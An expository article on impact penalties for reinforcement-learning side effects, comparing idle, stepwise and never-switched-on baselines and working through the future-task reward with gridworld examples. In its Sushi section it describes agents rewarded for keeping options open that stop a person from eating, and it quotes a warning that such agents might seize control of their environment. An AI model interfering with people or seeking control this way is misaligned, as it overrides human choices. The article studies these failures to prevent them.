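# Future-task penalties for side effects, and the choice between an idle and a never-switched-on baseline

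## Side effects, impact penalties and the comparison with doing nothing

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A side effect is a change the agent makes to its environment that its task did not require. The side-effects problem is to design a reward that discourages such changes without naming every one of them. Future-task methods, one proposed answer, reward the agent for finishing its task while still able to do other tasks. They compare that ability with that of a copy that had stood idle. Any such measurement needs a comparison world, and researchers have disagreed about which one to use.

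The usual illustration of side effects comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016). A robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the reward depends only on the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over, because doing so saves a little time and loses no reward. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the room also has electrical sockets that the robot could short and walls that it could damage. Writing out every such constraint is laborious and brittle, an objection also made in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), which introduced a set of small test environments. More generally, a reward that covers one aspect of a large environment gives no weight to the rest, so an agent that optimises it may cause a major disruption for a tiny advantage.

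Amodei and colleagues also expected side effects to be harmful on average, because the current state of the world partly reflects what people want and disturbing it moves it away from that. This is plausible but unproven, and they noted that an agent doesn't need to avoid side effects that everyone likes.

Some tasks require irreversible changes. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) contrast an agent that can reach its destination without breaking a vase, if it takes some extra time, with one that cannot make an omelette without breaking eggs. A rule against ever making the starting state unreachable would protect the vase, but it would also forbid the omelette, however valuable the omelette was. They therefore preferred to penalize such changes rather than prohibit them, so that a large enough benefit could outweigh the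 penalty.

### The link with the frame problem

The difficulty of listing everything that should stay the same resembles the frame problem in logic, which John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described in 1969. The problem is how to write down the effects of an action without also writing down its countless non-effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives an example with two rules, that painting an object gives it the new colour and that moving an object gives it the new position. If a red object in the house is painted blue and then moved to the garden, anyone would conclude that it is now blue and in the garden. The two rules imply only that it is in the garden, because neither excludes the possibility that moving an object changes its colour.

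One can add a rule for every property that each action leaves unchanged, but M actions and N properties would then require almost M × N extra rules. Logicians instead tried to state a default, the "common sense law of inertia", under which an action is assumed to leave a property unchanged unless there is evidence otherwise. Formalising this default took a great deal of work, but the narrow technical problem is now more or less solved.

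Rewards have the same gap. A designer is likely to specify what the agent should do and forget to specify what it should leave alone, which *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019) calls the frame properties of the task. The logicians' solution does not carry over, because their default concerns what will happen. A robot with a perfect model of the room can already predict that the vase will break, but it has no reason to avoid breaking it. An impact penalty is meant to provide a default reason by penalizing change in general.

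### States, rewards and the value of a state

Papers in this field describe the environment as a Markov decision process. At each time step the environment is in some state, a full description of the environment at that time. The agent takes an action, and a transition function gives the probability of each possible next state. A policy is a rule that picks an action, perhaps at random, in each state. The reward is a number the agent receives at each step.

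A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, so later rewards count for less. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) interpret γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so 1 − γ is the probability that it stops and something else begins.

The value of a state under a policy is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it follows the policy from that state. The optimal value is the highest value any policy achieves. For example, a task might give a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and nothing otherwise, with a discount factor γ of 0.9. The optimal value is then 0.9³, or about 0.73, if the goal is three steps away, and 0 if no policy can reach it. Optimal value therefore measures how well the agent can do a task, and most methods in this field use it that way.

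The no-op is the action of doing nothing for one time step. In the 2018 paper, Krakovna and colleagues define it as having the same effect as turning the agent off for that step.

### The general form of an impact penalty

An impact penalty makes it costly to change the world relative to some comparison world. In the notation of that same paper, the agent receives at each step

r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(sₜ₊₁; s′ₜ₊₁)

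Here r is the task reward for taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and sₜ₊₁ is the resulting state. The baseline state is s′ₜ₊₁, the deviation measure d turns the difference between sₜ₊₁ and s′ₜ₊₁ into a number, and β is a weight.

The penalty weight β determines whether the agent spares the vase but still breaks eggs for an omelette. Suppose that reaching the destination gives a reward of 1, that γ = 0.95, and that the route through the vase takes four steps while the detour takes six. The short route is then worth about 0.81 and the long one about 0.74, so the agent gains 0.08 by breaking the vase. If the omelette also takes six steps and gives a reward of 1, refusing to break eggs forfeits 0.74. With a penalty for a breakage between 0.08 and 0.74, the agent therefore walks round the vase and still makes the omelette. This range is wide because toy examples rarely combine high stakes with trivial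 ones. A more urgent errand would narrow it, and the designer would have to choose β again.

Other authors use different notation for the same idea. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed U = u − μR, where u is the utility of the task, R the penalty and μ the weight. They bounded u but not R, so that no success at the task could outweigh unlimited impact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, call the weight λ and treat the formula as a template that covers most published proposals.

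A designer can combine any of the baselines below with any deviation measure. Relative reachability measures the average loss, compared with the baseline, in how easily the agent can reach each state. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced attainable utility preservation (AUP), which penalises any change, up or down, in how well the agent could pursue a set of auxiliary goals. Separating the baseline from the measure helps to trace faults. An agent that is indifferent between breaking one vase and breaking a hundred has a badly chosen deviation measure, whereas the baseline can cause an agent to interfere with what other people are doing or undo its own work. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) adds a third component, the model the agent uses to predict the consequences of its actions. Most baselines also need a predictive model, because they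 refer to worlds that never came about.

### Four comparison worlds

Suppose an owner switches on a household robot at time 0. A ten-centimetre candle is burning in the room and loses one centimetre per time step. A chair and a parcel stand in the middle of the floor, and a cat lies on the rug. The owner, seeing that the robot is running, shuts the cat in the kitchen. The robot pushes the chair to the wall with its first action and puts the parcel on a shelf with its second. It is now time 2.

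The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. Here that is the room at time 0, with the candle at its full ten centimetres.

The idle baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had taken only no-ops since the start. In that world, the candle has burned down and the cat is in the kitchen, but the chair and the parcel have not moved.

The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had replaced only its last action with a no-op. In this baseline, the chair is therefore already at the wall and the parcel is still on the floor.

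The never-switched-on baseline, which Armstrong and Levinstein use, is the world in which nobody activated the agent. The candle has burned down in that world too, but the cat is still on the rug because the owner had no running robot to worry about.

| World at time 2 | Candle | Chair | Parcel | Cat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 8 cm | wall | shelf | kitchen |
| Starting-state baseline | 10 cm | middle | floor | rug |
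| Idle baseline | 8 cm | middle | floor | kitchen |
| Stepwise baseline | 8 cm | wall | floor | kitchen |
| Never-switched-on baseline | 8 cm | middle | floor | rug |

Papers often call the idle baseline the "inaction baseline", and some use that name for the never-switched-on baseline as well. Lindner and colleagues distinguish the two in a footnote, noting that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment even if the agent does nothing. The choice among the first three baselines is still open in newer work. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) considers each and adopts the stepwise baseline.

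None of the four is a standard of good performance. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that work on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact, not to judge how well the agent has done. The idle world may be a bad one, but not because of anything the agent did.

Turner and colleagues remark in the AUP paper that each of the first three baselines rests on a different assumption about how the environment comes to suit the reward that the designer should have written. The starting-state baseline assumes that the environment is already arranged suitably, as when a chair stands where someone wants it. The idle baseline assumes that processes under way at the start will produce the suitable arrangement, as when an owner lights a candle so that it will burn. The stepwise baseline assumes that such processes continue and adjust to what the agent does. If the robot moves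 the chair, for example, the owner may move the lamp to match, and the comparison should allow for that response.

The remark is an interpretation that no theorem supports, but it makes the disagreement about baselines easier to follow by treating a technical setting as a claim about people and their surroundings. It does not cover the never-switched-on baseline, but by the same reasoning that baseline would assume that the processes worth preserving are those of a world without the agent, including what people do when there is no machine to react to.

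*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* starts from the first of these assumptions but uses it differently. Its method infers from the initial state which features people care about, because a general penalty also applies to irreversible effects that people want.

### Power as the ability to do many tasks

Several of these methods measure what the agent could do, and their authors sometimes call this its power. The word has a narrow meaning here. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and compute it by averaging optimal value over many possible reward functions R:

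POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

V*(s) is the optimal value of state s for the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it already is, and the factor in front turns a discounted total into roughly an average per step. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent stays put forever, so its power is 1/2, the average of one draw. In a state where it can either stay or move permanently to one other state, its power is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The result depends on which goals are averaged. For example, if the only goal is to be in the dead end, the dead end has the most power.

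Breaking a vase lowers an agent's power in this sense, because the agent can no longer do any task that needs the vase. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, gave a reason for an agent to care about such losses. In their model, the agent starts work without knowing the true reward function, and a human reveals it at a random time that the agent cannot influence. They proved that the best policy until then trades off the average reward the agent expects to collect against its power when it learns the true reward function. A taxi driver without a passenger faces a similar choice and does well to wait near many likely customers.

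If the human has a fixed chance p of revealing the reward at each step, the solution takes the form of an average reward minus a penalty relative to a baseline policy, with weight p / (1 − p). This weight is about 0.11 at p = 0.1 and 1 at p = 0.5. With an idle baseline, however, the baseline term depends only on the starting state and the time, so it shifts every policy's score equally and doesn't change the agent's decisions. The idle baseline can affect those decisions only if the deviation measure does more than subtract, for example by ignoring gains, as relative reachability does, or by penalizing gains as well as losses, as AUP does.

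## Rewarding the ability to do future tasks: the box pushed into a corner

The first version of the future-task method has no baseline. In their 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues suggest that a broken vase matters because somebody may later want to put flowers in it. Krakovna remarked in a 2021 interview with AXRP, a podcast on AI safety research, that the damage wouldn't matter if the owner were going to throw the whole room away once the robot had crossed it. But an owner will usually want something else done in the same room, and can't say in advance what it will be.

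The paper therefore treats the current task as the first of two. The second task is unknown and begins in whatever state the first leaves behind, so an agent that breaks the vase has to start its next task with a broken vase. The designer can then reward the agent for how well it could do that next task.

### The future-task reward

Each possible future task i consists of reaching one goal state gᵢ. It gives a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing otherwise. The goal distance Nᵢ(s) is the number of steps that an optimal policy needs to get from state s to gᵢ. The optimal value of the task is therefore

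Vᵢ*(s) = E[γ^Nᵢ(s)]

where E stands for the average over chance, and an unreachable goal counts as 0. Averaging the discount, and not the distance itself, keeps the formula usable when a goal is only sometimes within reach. Suppose that γ = 0.9 and that a goal is two steps away, but a door on the way jams for good half the time. The average distance is infinite, whereas the value is half of 0.81, or about 0.41.

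The agent receives the following auxiliary reward in addition to the reward for its task:

r_aux(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ*(s)

F(i) is the probability of drawing task i. Krakovna and colleagues use a uniform distribution, so every state of the environment is equally likely to be the goal. The weight β sets the importance of future tasks relative to the current one. The factor D(s) is 1 if the current task ends in state s, and 1 − γ otherwise.

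D follows from the paper's interpretation of γ as the probability that the current task continues, and from the assumption that another task is certain to begin once the agent has finished. On a four-step route with γ = 0.9, the five states from first to last get discounted weights of 0.1, 0.09, 0.081, 0.073 and 0.656, which add up to 1. The total auxiliary reward is therefore β times the agent's expected ability to do future tasks when the current task stops, for whatever reason. Standing still doesn't inflate this reward, because an agent that waits forever in a state with an average value of A gets βA, the same as if its task had ended there at once.

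The algorithm estimates the sum by sampling. It draws a future task, simulates an optimal policy for it from the current state, and records γᵗ if the policy completes the task after t steps or 0 if it runs out of time. It then averages these values over several draws. The agent never carries out any of these tasks.

### Pushing the box aside or into the corner

The Box environment comes from *AI Safety Gridworlds*. A box blocks the agent's way to its goal. On the shortest path, the agent pushes the box down into a corner, where it stays permanently. On a slightly longer path, the agent pushes the box to the right and could push it back later. Pushing it back would leave the agent on the other side of the box, so neither path lets the agent return to the exact starting state.

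To see how the future-task reward separates the two paths, suppose γ = 0.9 and there are only four possible goal states, one of which is the start.

| Goal state | Steps away, box aside | Value | Steps away, box in corner | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.90 |
| B | 2 | 0.81 | unreachable | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0.73 | unreachable | 0 |
| Start | unreachable | 0 | unreachable | 0 |
| Average | | 0.61 | | 0.225 |

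Suppose the current task gives a reward of 1, the corner route takes four steps and the careful route takes six. If we ignore the auxiliary reward the agent collects on the way, the corner route is worth 0.9⁴ × (1 + 0.225β) and the careful route 0.9⁶ × (1 + 0.61β). With no weight on future tasks (β = 0), the corner route is worth more, at 0.66 against 0.53. The careful route is worth more once β exceeds about 0.71.

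An older and common way to discourage damage is to reward reversibility, the agent's ability to return to the starting state. This is a special case of the future-task reward in which the only future task is to reach the starting state. In the table, that reward is 0 on both paths, so no weight on it can make the agent prefer the careful one. The omelette example has the same problem, as Krakovna and colleagues point out, because breaking the first egg already makes the starting state unreachable. The reversibility reward is therefore no lower if the kitchen burns down as well.

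Krakovna conceded to AXRP that the unreachable start is an accident of this particular puzzle, but thought the puzzle shows something important, that irreversibility comes in degrees. A box against a wall can still slide along it, but a box in a corner can't move at all. A reward that depends on many goal states reflects this difference because the box against the wall leaves more of them within reach.

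Since the start is one of the goals in the uniform draw, the paper concludes that the future-task reward penalizes every side effect that the reversibility reward penalizes. This is correct, but the penalties can differ greatly in size. In an environment with 10,000 states, the start carries a ten-thousandth of the weight, so an agent that can no longer return to it, but can still reach every other state as easily as before, loses almost none of the future-task reward.

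### Choosing the weight

Krakovna and colleagues choose the highest β at which the agent still completes its current task. β has an upper limit because an agent that never finishes also collects the auxiliary reward. Suppose that in the example above the four goal states lie 0, 2, 3 and 4 steps from the start, which gives an average value of 0.80, and that the agent keeps this value until its last step. Standing still forever is then worth 0.80β. Finishing by the careful route lowers the average to 0.61 but earns the task reward of 1, so the agent gains by finishing only if 0.19β is less than 1, or β is below about 5.3. The same assumption lowers the threshold for preferring the careful route from 0.71 to about 0.45, because the agent keeps its full set of options for two steps longer. Any β between about 0.45 and 5.3 would therefore lead the agent to finish by the careful route.

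This rule is attractive because the designer only has to check whether the agent does its job, without knowing or counting the possible side effects. But the right weight depends on the size of the environment. With 10,000 equally likely goals, an action that puts ten of them out of reach lowers the average value by at most 0.001, so a weight that protects the box in a tiny room may be far too small in a house. This helps explain why the experiments needed a search over eight weights from 0.3 to 1,000.

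On AXRP, Krakovna advised designers of a new system to start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent begins to do something. If the reductions are too large, the designer may skip the useful range and end up with an agent that does its job and ignores the damage. The useful range was broad in Box, but she didn't know whether it would be in more complex environments. She expected designers to tune the weight in simulations close to the real setting, and called this an unsatisfying answer.

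### The experiments

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in gridworlds, small environments made of squares, in which the agent can step in four directions or stay put. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path and the agent can walk around it. Box is the environment described above. Soko-coin adapts the puzzle game Sokoban, with two or three boxes and an equal number of coins. The agent gets a reward of 1 for each coin, and it can reach the coins faster by pushing boxes into places from which it can't retrieve them. Coins vanish when the agent collects them, so the task itself requires irreversible changes.

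All the agents used Q-learning, a method that keeps an estimate of the value of each action in each state and updates it with experience. They estimated the future-task reward from a sample of ten possible tasks. Some agents computed the values of those tasks exactly. Others used a small neural network, a universal value function approximator, which takes the current state and a goal state and estimates the value of the goal. The network can estimate values even for goals that rarely came up in training, so it doesn't need a stored value for each pair of states.

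Training lasted 50,000 episodes in Vase and Box. In Soko-coin it lasted a million episodes for the exact agents and 100,000 for the network agents. The figures below are averages over the last 1,000 episodes, when the agents had stopped exploring. The exact agents had 10 random seeds (separate training runs that differ only in their random choices) and the network agents had 50.

| Side effects per episode | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
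|---|---|---|---|---|
| No auxiliary reward | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility reward | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future-task reward, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | out of memory |
| Future-task reward, network | 0.12 ± 0.05 | 0.22 ± 0.06 | 0.53 ± 0.09 | 1.04 ± 0.12 |

The reversibility reward protects the vase because the agent can cross the room without doing anything irreversible. It makes no difference in the other environments, as expected from the calculation above. The exact future-task agents caused no side effects wherever they could run. Each had converged to the best policy for its combined reward, so the absence of side effects was due to the reward, not lucky training. Adding an idle reference agent to the comparison did not change any of these results.

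There is weaker evidence that the method scales up. The exact version ran out of memory with three boxes, which is still a very small world. The network version ran there at 0.2 seconds per episode, and Krakovna and colleagues see some promise in it. But its side effects, as a share of the damage done by an agent with no auxiliary reward, rose from 12% in Vase to 22% in Box, 27% in Soko-coin with two boxes and 35% with three. Four environments that differ in several ways can't establish a trend. The two versions are also not strictly comparable, because the network agents had a discount factor of 0.95 rather than 0.99, and the rule for choosing β required them to earn only 90% of the full task reward. Still, these results give no reason to expect the network to do better in a larger world. In 2021 Krakovna told AXRP that no one had yet done even the basic test, in which a robot crosses a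 realistic room and walks around the vases.

### Which future tasks?

Krakovna and colleagues claim that their approach reduces the complex problem of defining side effects to the simpler one of defining possible future tasks. This is fair in a gridworld, where the program can draw uniformly from a set of possible states without anyone having to make a judgement.

A uniform draw still favours some objects over others, because it gives more weight to objects described in more detail. Suppose the description of a room records whether a vase is intact and in which of 100 places a lamp stands. Breaking the vase puts half of all states out of reach, while gluing the lamp to the floor puts 99% of them out of reach. If we ignore distances, gluing the lamp counts as almost twice as bad as breaking the vase. If the designer also records which of 100 spots on the shelf the intact vase occupies, breaking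 it becomes as bad as gluing the lamp.

The problem is much worse in the real world. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, pointed out that returning to an earlier state can't mean putting every air molecule back where it was. If states were that detailed, nearly every goal drawn uniformly would be an exact arrangement of air molecules that no robot could produce. The average value would be close to 0 whether or not the box was in the corner.

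Krakovna answered that the description of the world should be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to people. If someone prefers green vases to red ones, the description has to record the colour, but it can leave out the molecules. She hoped that a household robot trained on tasks people gave it would form internal features for objects and their properties, and that designers could define the future tasks using those features. She had not tried to build this. The 2020 paper had criticised rival methods for requiring a set of state features, which adds to the designer's work. Outside a gridworld, the future-task method seems to need one too, so it loses some of its original appeal.

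Coarser goals also weaken the assumption that simple goals with a reward of 1 or 0 are enough. The paper's argument is that more complex tasks often break down into simple ones, so an agent that avoids breaking either of two vases can also do a task that needs both. This works for vases, but not for things that run out. With one tin of paint left, an agent may be able to paint the door or the fence but not both. If every goal is a complete description of the environment, the state in which both are painted is itself a goal, so losing the ability to reach it counts. If the goals are only "the door is painted" and "the fence is painted", the agent could waste one of two tins without reducing the average, beyond the effect of a few extra steps.

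The average can also stay the same if an agent breaks the vase but frees a jammed drawer, because the goals it gains may cancel those it loses. Krakovna and colleagues raise this objection against empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent's actions give it over future states. In their example, an agent that replaces one object with another can keep the same empowerment even though it can no longer reach some states. The basic future-task reward has the same weakness whenever the gained and lost goals have equal weight and are equally far away.

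### The bucket by the pool

A harder problem is that choosing the future tasks may require knowing what people value. Armstrong (2019), in *Reversible changes*, gives the example of a robot that has to wade through a shallow pool. The fastest way across is to run through and kick in a bucket of water standing at the edge. The bucket's water has a slightly different balance of salts from the pool's. If people care only about having roughly that much water, the robot can undo the kick by refilling the bucket from the pool. If someone balanced the salts for an industrial process, undoing it takes a lot of work, and if the water is from the last bath that somebody's late husband took, it can't be undone.

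To calculate the future-task reward in these cases, suppose that γ = 0.9, that refilling the bucket takes two steps and that restoring the salts takes twenty. Before the kick, the bucket already satisfies all three goals, so each has a value of 1. Afterwards, the goal of having a bucket of water has a value of 0.81, having one with the right salts 0.12, and having that same water 0. The kick therefore reduces the reward by 0.19β if only the quantity of water matters, by 0.88β if the salts matter, and by β if the widow's feelings matter. If the reward instead weights the three goals equally, the reduction is about 0.69β regardless of who owns the bucket or what it is for.

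Armstrong argues that the robot should not always walk around the bucket. Almost any action does huge and irreversible harm by the standards of some possible set of preferences, so a robot that avoided all such harm would do nothing. The robot must be allowed to kick the bucket in some cases and required to in others, and only human preferences distinguish these from the cases in which it must not.

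Some who replied to him thought that a measure could achieve a lot without that knowledge. Michael Cohen argued that most goals don't depend on the exact atoms in the bucket. If a mixture takes a lot of effort to recreate, losing it sets back every goal that needs it by roughly that effort, so a neutral measure would protect it more than a mixture that is easy to replace. He was discussing AUP, and was unsure that it would work so neatly, but goal distance has the same property. This is a good answer for the industrial bucket, but it doesn't help the widow, because the bath water has no special use and nothing in its physical make-up sets it apart.

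Alexander Turner, the lead author of the AUP paper, objected to this framing. In his view, an impact measure has to stop the agent from taking away people's power to get it to do what they want, but it doesn't have to work out what would affect them least. He thought a robot that needlessly avoids a bucket does no great harm. Armstrong replied that in other situations the robot would need to kick the equivalent of the bucket. They disagree partly about how much an impact measure should achieve. One that failed to protect a widow's keepsake could still prevent a catastrophe, but it wouldn't solve the side-effects problem as this literature usually states it.

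Krakovna accepted the example and described two ways to include human preferences. The weight β can express how much the bucket matters relative to the task. If the robot is on its way to put out a fire at the far end of the pool, the designer sets β low. Separate weights on the goals (a different F in the notation above) can express how much the bucket matters in itself. The agent might infer these weights from the starting state. She didn't think an impact measure had to be value-neutral, as long as it needed less information about preferences than teaching an agent human values in general. Armstrong said they then fully agreed. In his view, a measure needs some human preferences but not all, because people with very different values can agree on what counts as a small impact.

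### Whether an impact measure can be value-neutral

An impact penalty is most useful as insurance, in case the designer's attempt to give the agent the right values has failed. A penalty that relies on the same knowledge of values as that attempt may fail at the same time, which is a good reason to want a neutral one.

Rohin Shah, the first author of *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, has argued that this insurance is probably not available. He expects a conflict between three properties: objectivity (the measure doesn't depend on human values), safety (it prevents every catastrophic plan), and usefulness (the agent can still do worthwhile work). A penalty that forbids every large change would be objective and safe, but the agent would do nothing. For the agent to be useful, the measure has to allow some large changes, and allowing the right ones requires information about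 human values.

One of Shah's examples is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. If people had valued human superiority at games very highly, AlphaGo would have been a catastrophe. A measure that ignores values would have to treat AlphaGo the same way in that world as in ours. Shah said that he had not proven his claim, and the example is limited because few people dispute that extinction would be a catastrophe. A neutral measure might exclude only outcomes as large as extinction. It would still have to permit the large changes that people want, such as a cure for a common disease, and it is not obvious how it could.

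By 2021 Krakovna largely agreed. On AXRP, Filan asked her about two cases that both leave the world physically very different from how it would have been. In the first, a butterfly's wingbeat changes all the weather on Earth a year later, which probably shouldn't count as a side effect. In the second, somebody deliberately steers a hurricane into a major city, which should. She answered that a measure both value-neutral and useful was probably impossible, and credited the point to Shah. This was a concession, because the uniform draw over goal states had been an attempt to do without information about human values. The 2020 paper had, however, already suggested learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback.

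If designers have to learn human preferences anyway, they might learn a complete reward function and leave out the impact penalty. Krakovna was not certain that the penalty would save any work, but she saw an advantage in keeping it because people could inspect a separate term for low impact more easily than a single learned reward that mixed low impact with everything else.

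## Adding an idle reference agent: sushi on a conveyor belt

The basic future-task reward depends only on the state of the environment, so it falls whenever a possible task becomes harder, whether the agent or someone else caused the change. This is harmless in a room where only the agent moves things, but if other people are present, the agent can gain reward by stopping them from using things up.

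Krakovna and colleagues built a small environment in their 2018 paper to show the problem. A dish of sushi sits on a conveyor belt that moves one square to the right after each of the agent's actions. If the dish reaches the end of the belt, a hungry person eats the sushi. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, but on the way it can push the dish off the belt by stepping into its square. Once the person has eaten the sushi, no task that involves it is possible. An agent rewarded for its ability to do such tasks therefore pushes the dish off the belt, which keeps the person from eating.

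This is an example of interference, which means departing from the default course of action for a reason other than the task. People close off options all the time by eating, building and making decisions. In a note added to her interview with AXRP, Krakovna warned that an agent with an incentive to interfere might try to gain control of its environment to keep it stable and stop humans from closing off options.

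### A definition of interference

The 2018 paper described interference only informally. Krakovna later found that other researchers using the Sushi environment were not interpreting it as she had intended, so the 2020 paper defines interference formally.

It starts from a baseline policy π′, which represents the default course of action, such as doing nothing. The agent should depart from this policy only to complete its task. To check whether an auxiliary reward gives it any other reason to do so, Krakovna and colleagues set the task reward to zero everywhere. The agent then collects only the auxiliary reward, and the no-reward value of a policy π is

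W_π(s₀) = E[Σₜ γᵗ · r_aux(sₜ)]

There is an interference incentive if some policy π has a higher no-reward value than the baseline policy π′, that is, if W_π(s₀) > W_π′(s₀). To avoid this incentive, an agent with no task should gain nothing by departing from the baseline.

The paper's appendix gives an example with two states, x₀ and x₁. The agent starts in x₀. Action a moves it to x₁ permanently, and action b keeps it in x₀. The default policy always chooses a. We can think of x₀ as the room with the sushi still there, x₁ as the room after the sushi has been eaten, and b as holding the sushi back.

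Each state is the goal of one future task. In x₀, the agent has already reached the first goal, which is worth 1, and is one step from the second, which is worth γ. In x₁, the second goal is worth 1 and the first is worth 0 because the agent can't go back.

Suppose γ = 0.9, β = 1 and both tasks are equally likely. The auxiliary reward per step is 0.1 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.095 in x₀ and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 in x₁. Every policy collects the same 0.095 at the first step, so we can leave that out. The discounted weights of all later steps add up to 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Following the default therefore earns 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, while holding the dish back to stay in x₀ earns 9 × 0.095 = 0.855, almost twice as much.

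This doesn't depend on an unusual choice of future tasks. Staying put earns more whenever F(0) > (1 − γ) × F(1), where F(0) and F(1) are the probabilities of the two tasks. At γ = 0.9, the task that needs x₀ must have a probability above about 9%. At γ = 0.99, 1% is enough. The more weight an agent gives to later rewards, the less likely a future sushi task has to be for the agent to interfere.

### The reference agent

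The remedy in the 2020 paper is to compare the agent with a reference agent, an imagined copy that idles during the current task and then attempts the same future task. The corrected algorithm works as follows.

1. After T steps of the current task, the agent is in state s_T. The algorithm runs the baseline policy from the starting state for the same number of steps, which puts the reference agent in state s′_T.
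2. The algorithm draws a future task i, with goal state gᵢ.
3. It simulates the optimal policy for that task from both states, once for the agent and once for the reference agent.
4. If one of them reaches the goal first, it stays there and waits for the other.
5. If both are at the goal after t steps, the algorithm records γᵗ. If time runs out, it records 0.
6. It averages over several draws, multiplies by β and D as before, and adds the result to the task reward.

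The agent then takes its next real action, the reference agent takes the next action of the baseline policy, and the procedure repeats. The two copies are in separate simulated worlds, so they can't interfere with each other. Both worlds have run for the same length of time. If the diner has finished eating in the reference agent's world, no sushi task gives any reward, even if the real agent is holding the dish.

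The method needs the rule about waiting. Suppose a neighbour is about to carry a ladder from one step away to ten steps away. The reference agent lets this happen and can still reach the ladder, so a task that needs the ladder stays on the list of future tasks. If the agent received its reward as soon as it arrived, the task would be worth 0.9 to an agent that blocked the neighbour and 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35, to one that didn't. Because the agent has to wait for the reference agent, the task is worth 0.35 either way, and the agent gains nothing by blocking the neighbour.

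In the two-state example, the reference agent is in x₁ from the second step onwards. It can't return to x₀, so the first task now adds no reward, whatever the agent does. An agent that stays in x₀ is one step from the second goal, which is worth 0.9. It collects 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.045 per step, or 0.405 in total. An agent that follows the default still earns 0.45, so following the default is now better.

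### The value of a shared task

Suppose the agent needs n steps to reach the goal and the reference agent needs n′. They are both there after max(n, n′) steps. The value of the future task is therefore

Vᵢ*(s, s′) = E[γ^max(Nᵢ(s), Nᵢ(s′))]

where Nᵢ is the goal distance from each state. This is the paper's first proposition. Its proof checks the formula against the Bellman equation, which relates the value of a situation to its value one step later. If both copies are at the goal, both distances are 0 and the value is 1, as it should be. Otherwise, each copy that has not arrived moves one step closer, so the larger distance falls by one. Multiplying the later value by γ then gives back the value at the start.

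In a deterministic world, where each action has only one possible result, the average disappears. Since γ is less than 1, the larger distance gives the smaller value:

γ^max(n, n′) = min(γⁿ, γⁿ′) = min(Vᵢ*(s), Vᵢ*(s′))

The agent gets credit for its ability to do each task, but never for more than the reference agent's ability.

Krakovna and colleagues also state the first proposition for random worlds, but there it needs the extra assumption that the best policy for a copy acting alone is also the best for one that may have to wait. Suppose a safe route takes three steps, while a risky one takes a single step but fails permanently 15% of the time. A copy acting alone does better on the risky route, at 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.77 against 0.73. If the reference agent needs three steps anyway, arriving early gains nothing, and the risky route is worth only 0.85 × 0.73 = 0.62. The formula gives 0.62,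 although the safe route would give 0.73. Random events also cause a more serious problem for the comparison with the reference agent.

To see the effect of taking the minimum for each task separately, suppose γ = 0.9, there are only four possible goals, and the diner would have finished eating by now if the agent had stood idle.

| Goal | Value if the agent took the sushi | Value if it stood idle | Smaller of the two |
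|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi on the shelf | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
| Sushi in the fridge | 0.810 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty dish in the sink | 0.656 | 0.810 | 0.656 |
| Agent at the window | 0.729 | 0.729 | 0.729 |
| Average | 0.774 | 0.385 | 0.346 |

The basic future-task reward gives the agent 0.774 for taking the sushi and 0.385 for leaving it. With the reference agent, taking it is worth only 0.346. The agent gets no credit for the two new sushi tasks, and it loses a little because it would have to give the food back before it could wash the dish.

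### Why idling is optimal when there is no task

The second proposition states that, in a deterministic environment, no policy has a higher no-reward value than the baseline policy. The proof takes only a few lines. At any time T, let nᵢ be the agent's distance to goal i and n′ᵢ the reference agent's. Then, whatever the agent has done so far,

γ^max(nᵢ, n′ᵢ) ≤ γ^n′ᵢ

An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so its distances equal the reference agent's and it reaches this upper limit for every task at every step. Averaging over tasks and taking the discounted sum over steps preserves the inequality, so W_π(s₀) ≤ W_π′(s₀).

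The theorem holds for any distribution over future tasks, whether the designer uses a uniform one or learns one from human feedback. The baseline policy can also be anything the designer supplies, good or bad, rather than just no-ops.

The proposition has some limits even in deterministic worlds. Its proof gives every step the weight 1 − γ, so it leaves out policies that end the current task. An agent that could end its task just before the diner eats would get full credit for sushi tasks that both copies could still do at that moment, and it could earn more than an idle agent. This is an incentive to hurry rather than to take the sushi, but it meets the formal definition of interference. The proposition also allows ties. If taking the sushi made no difference to any task the reference agent could do, the agent would have no reason either to take it or to leave it.

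On AXRP, Filan raised a different objection to the definition, which requires the default to be the best policy when there is no task but does not say how to rank the others. That ranking matters once there is a task, because the agent then has to leave the default.

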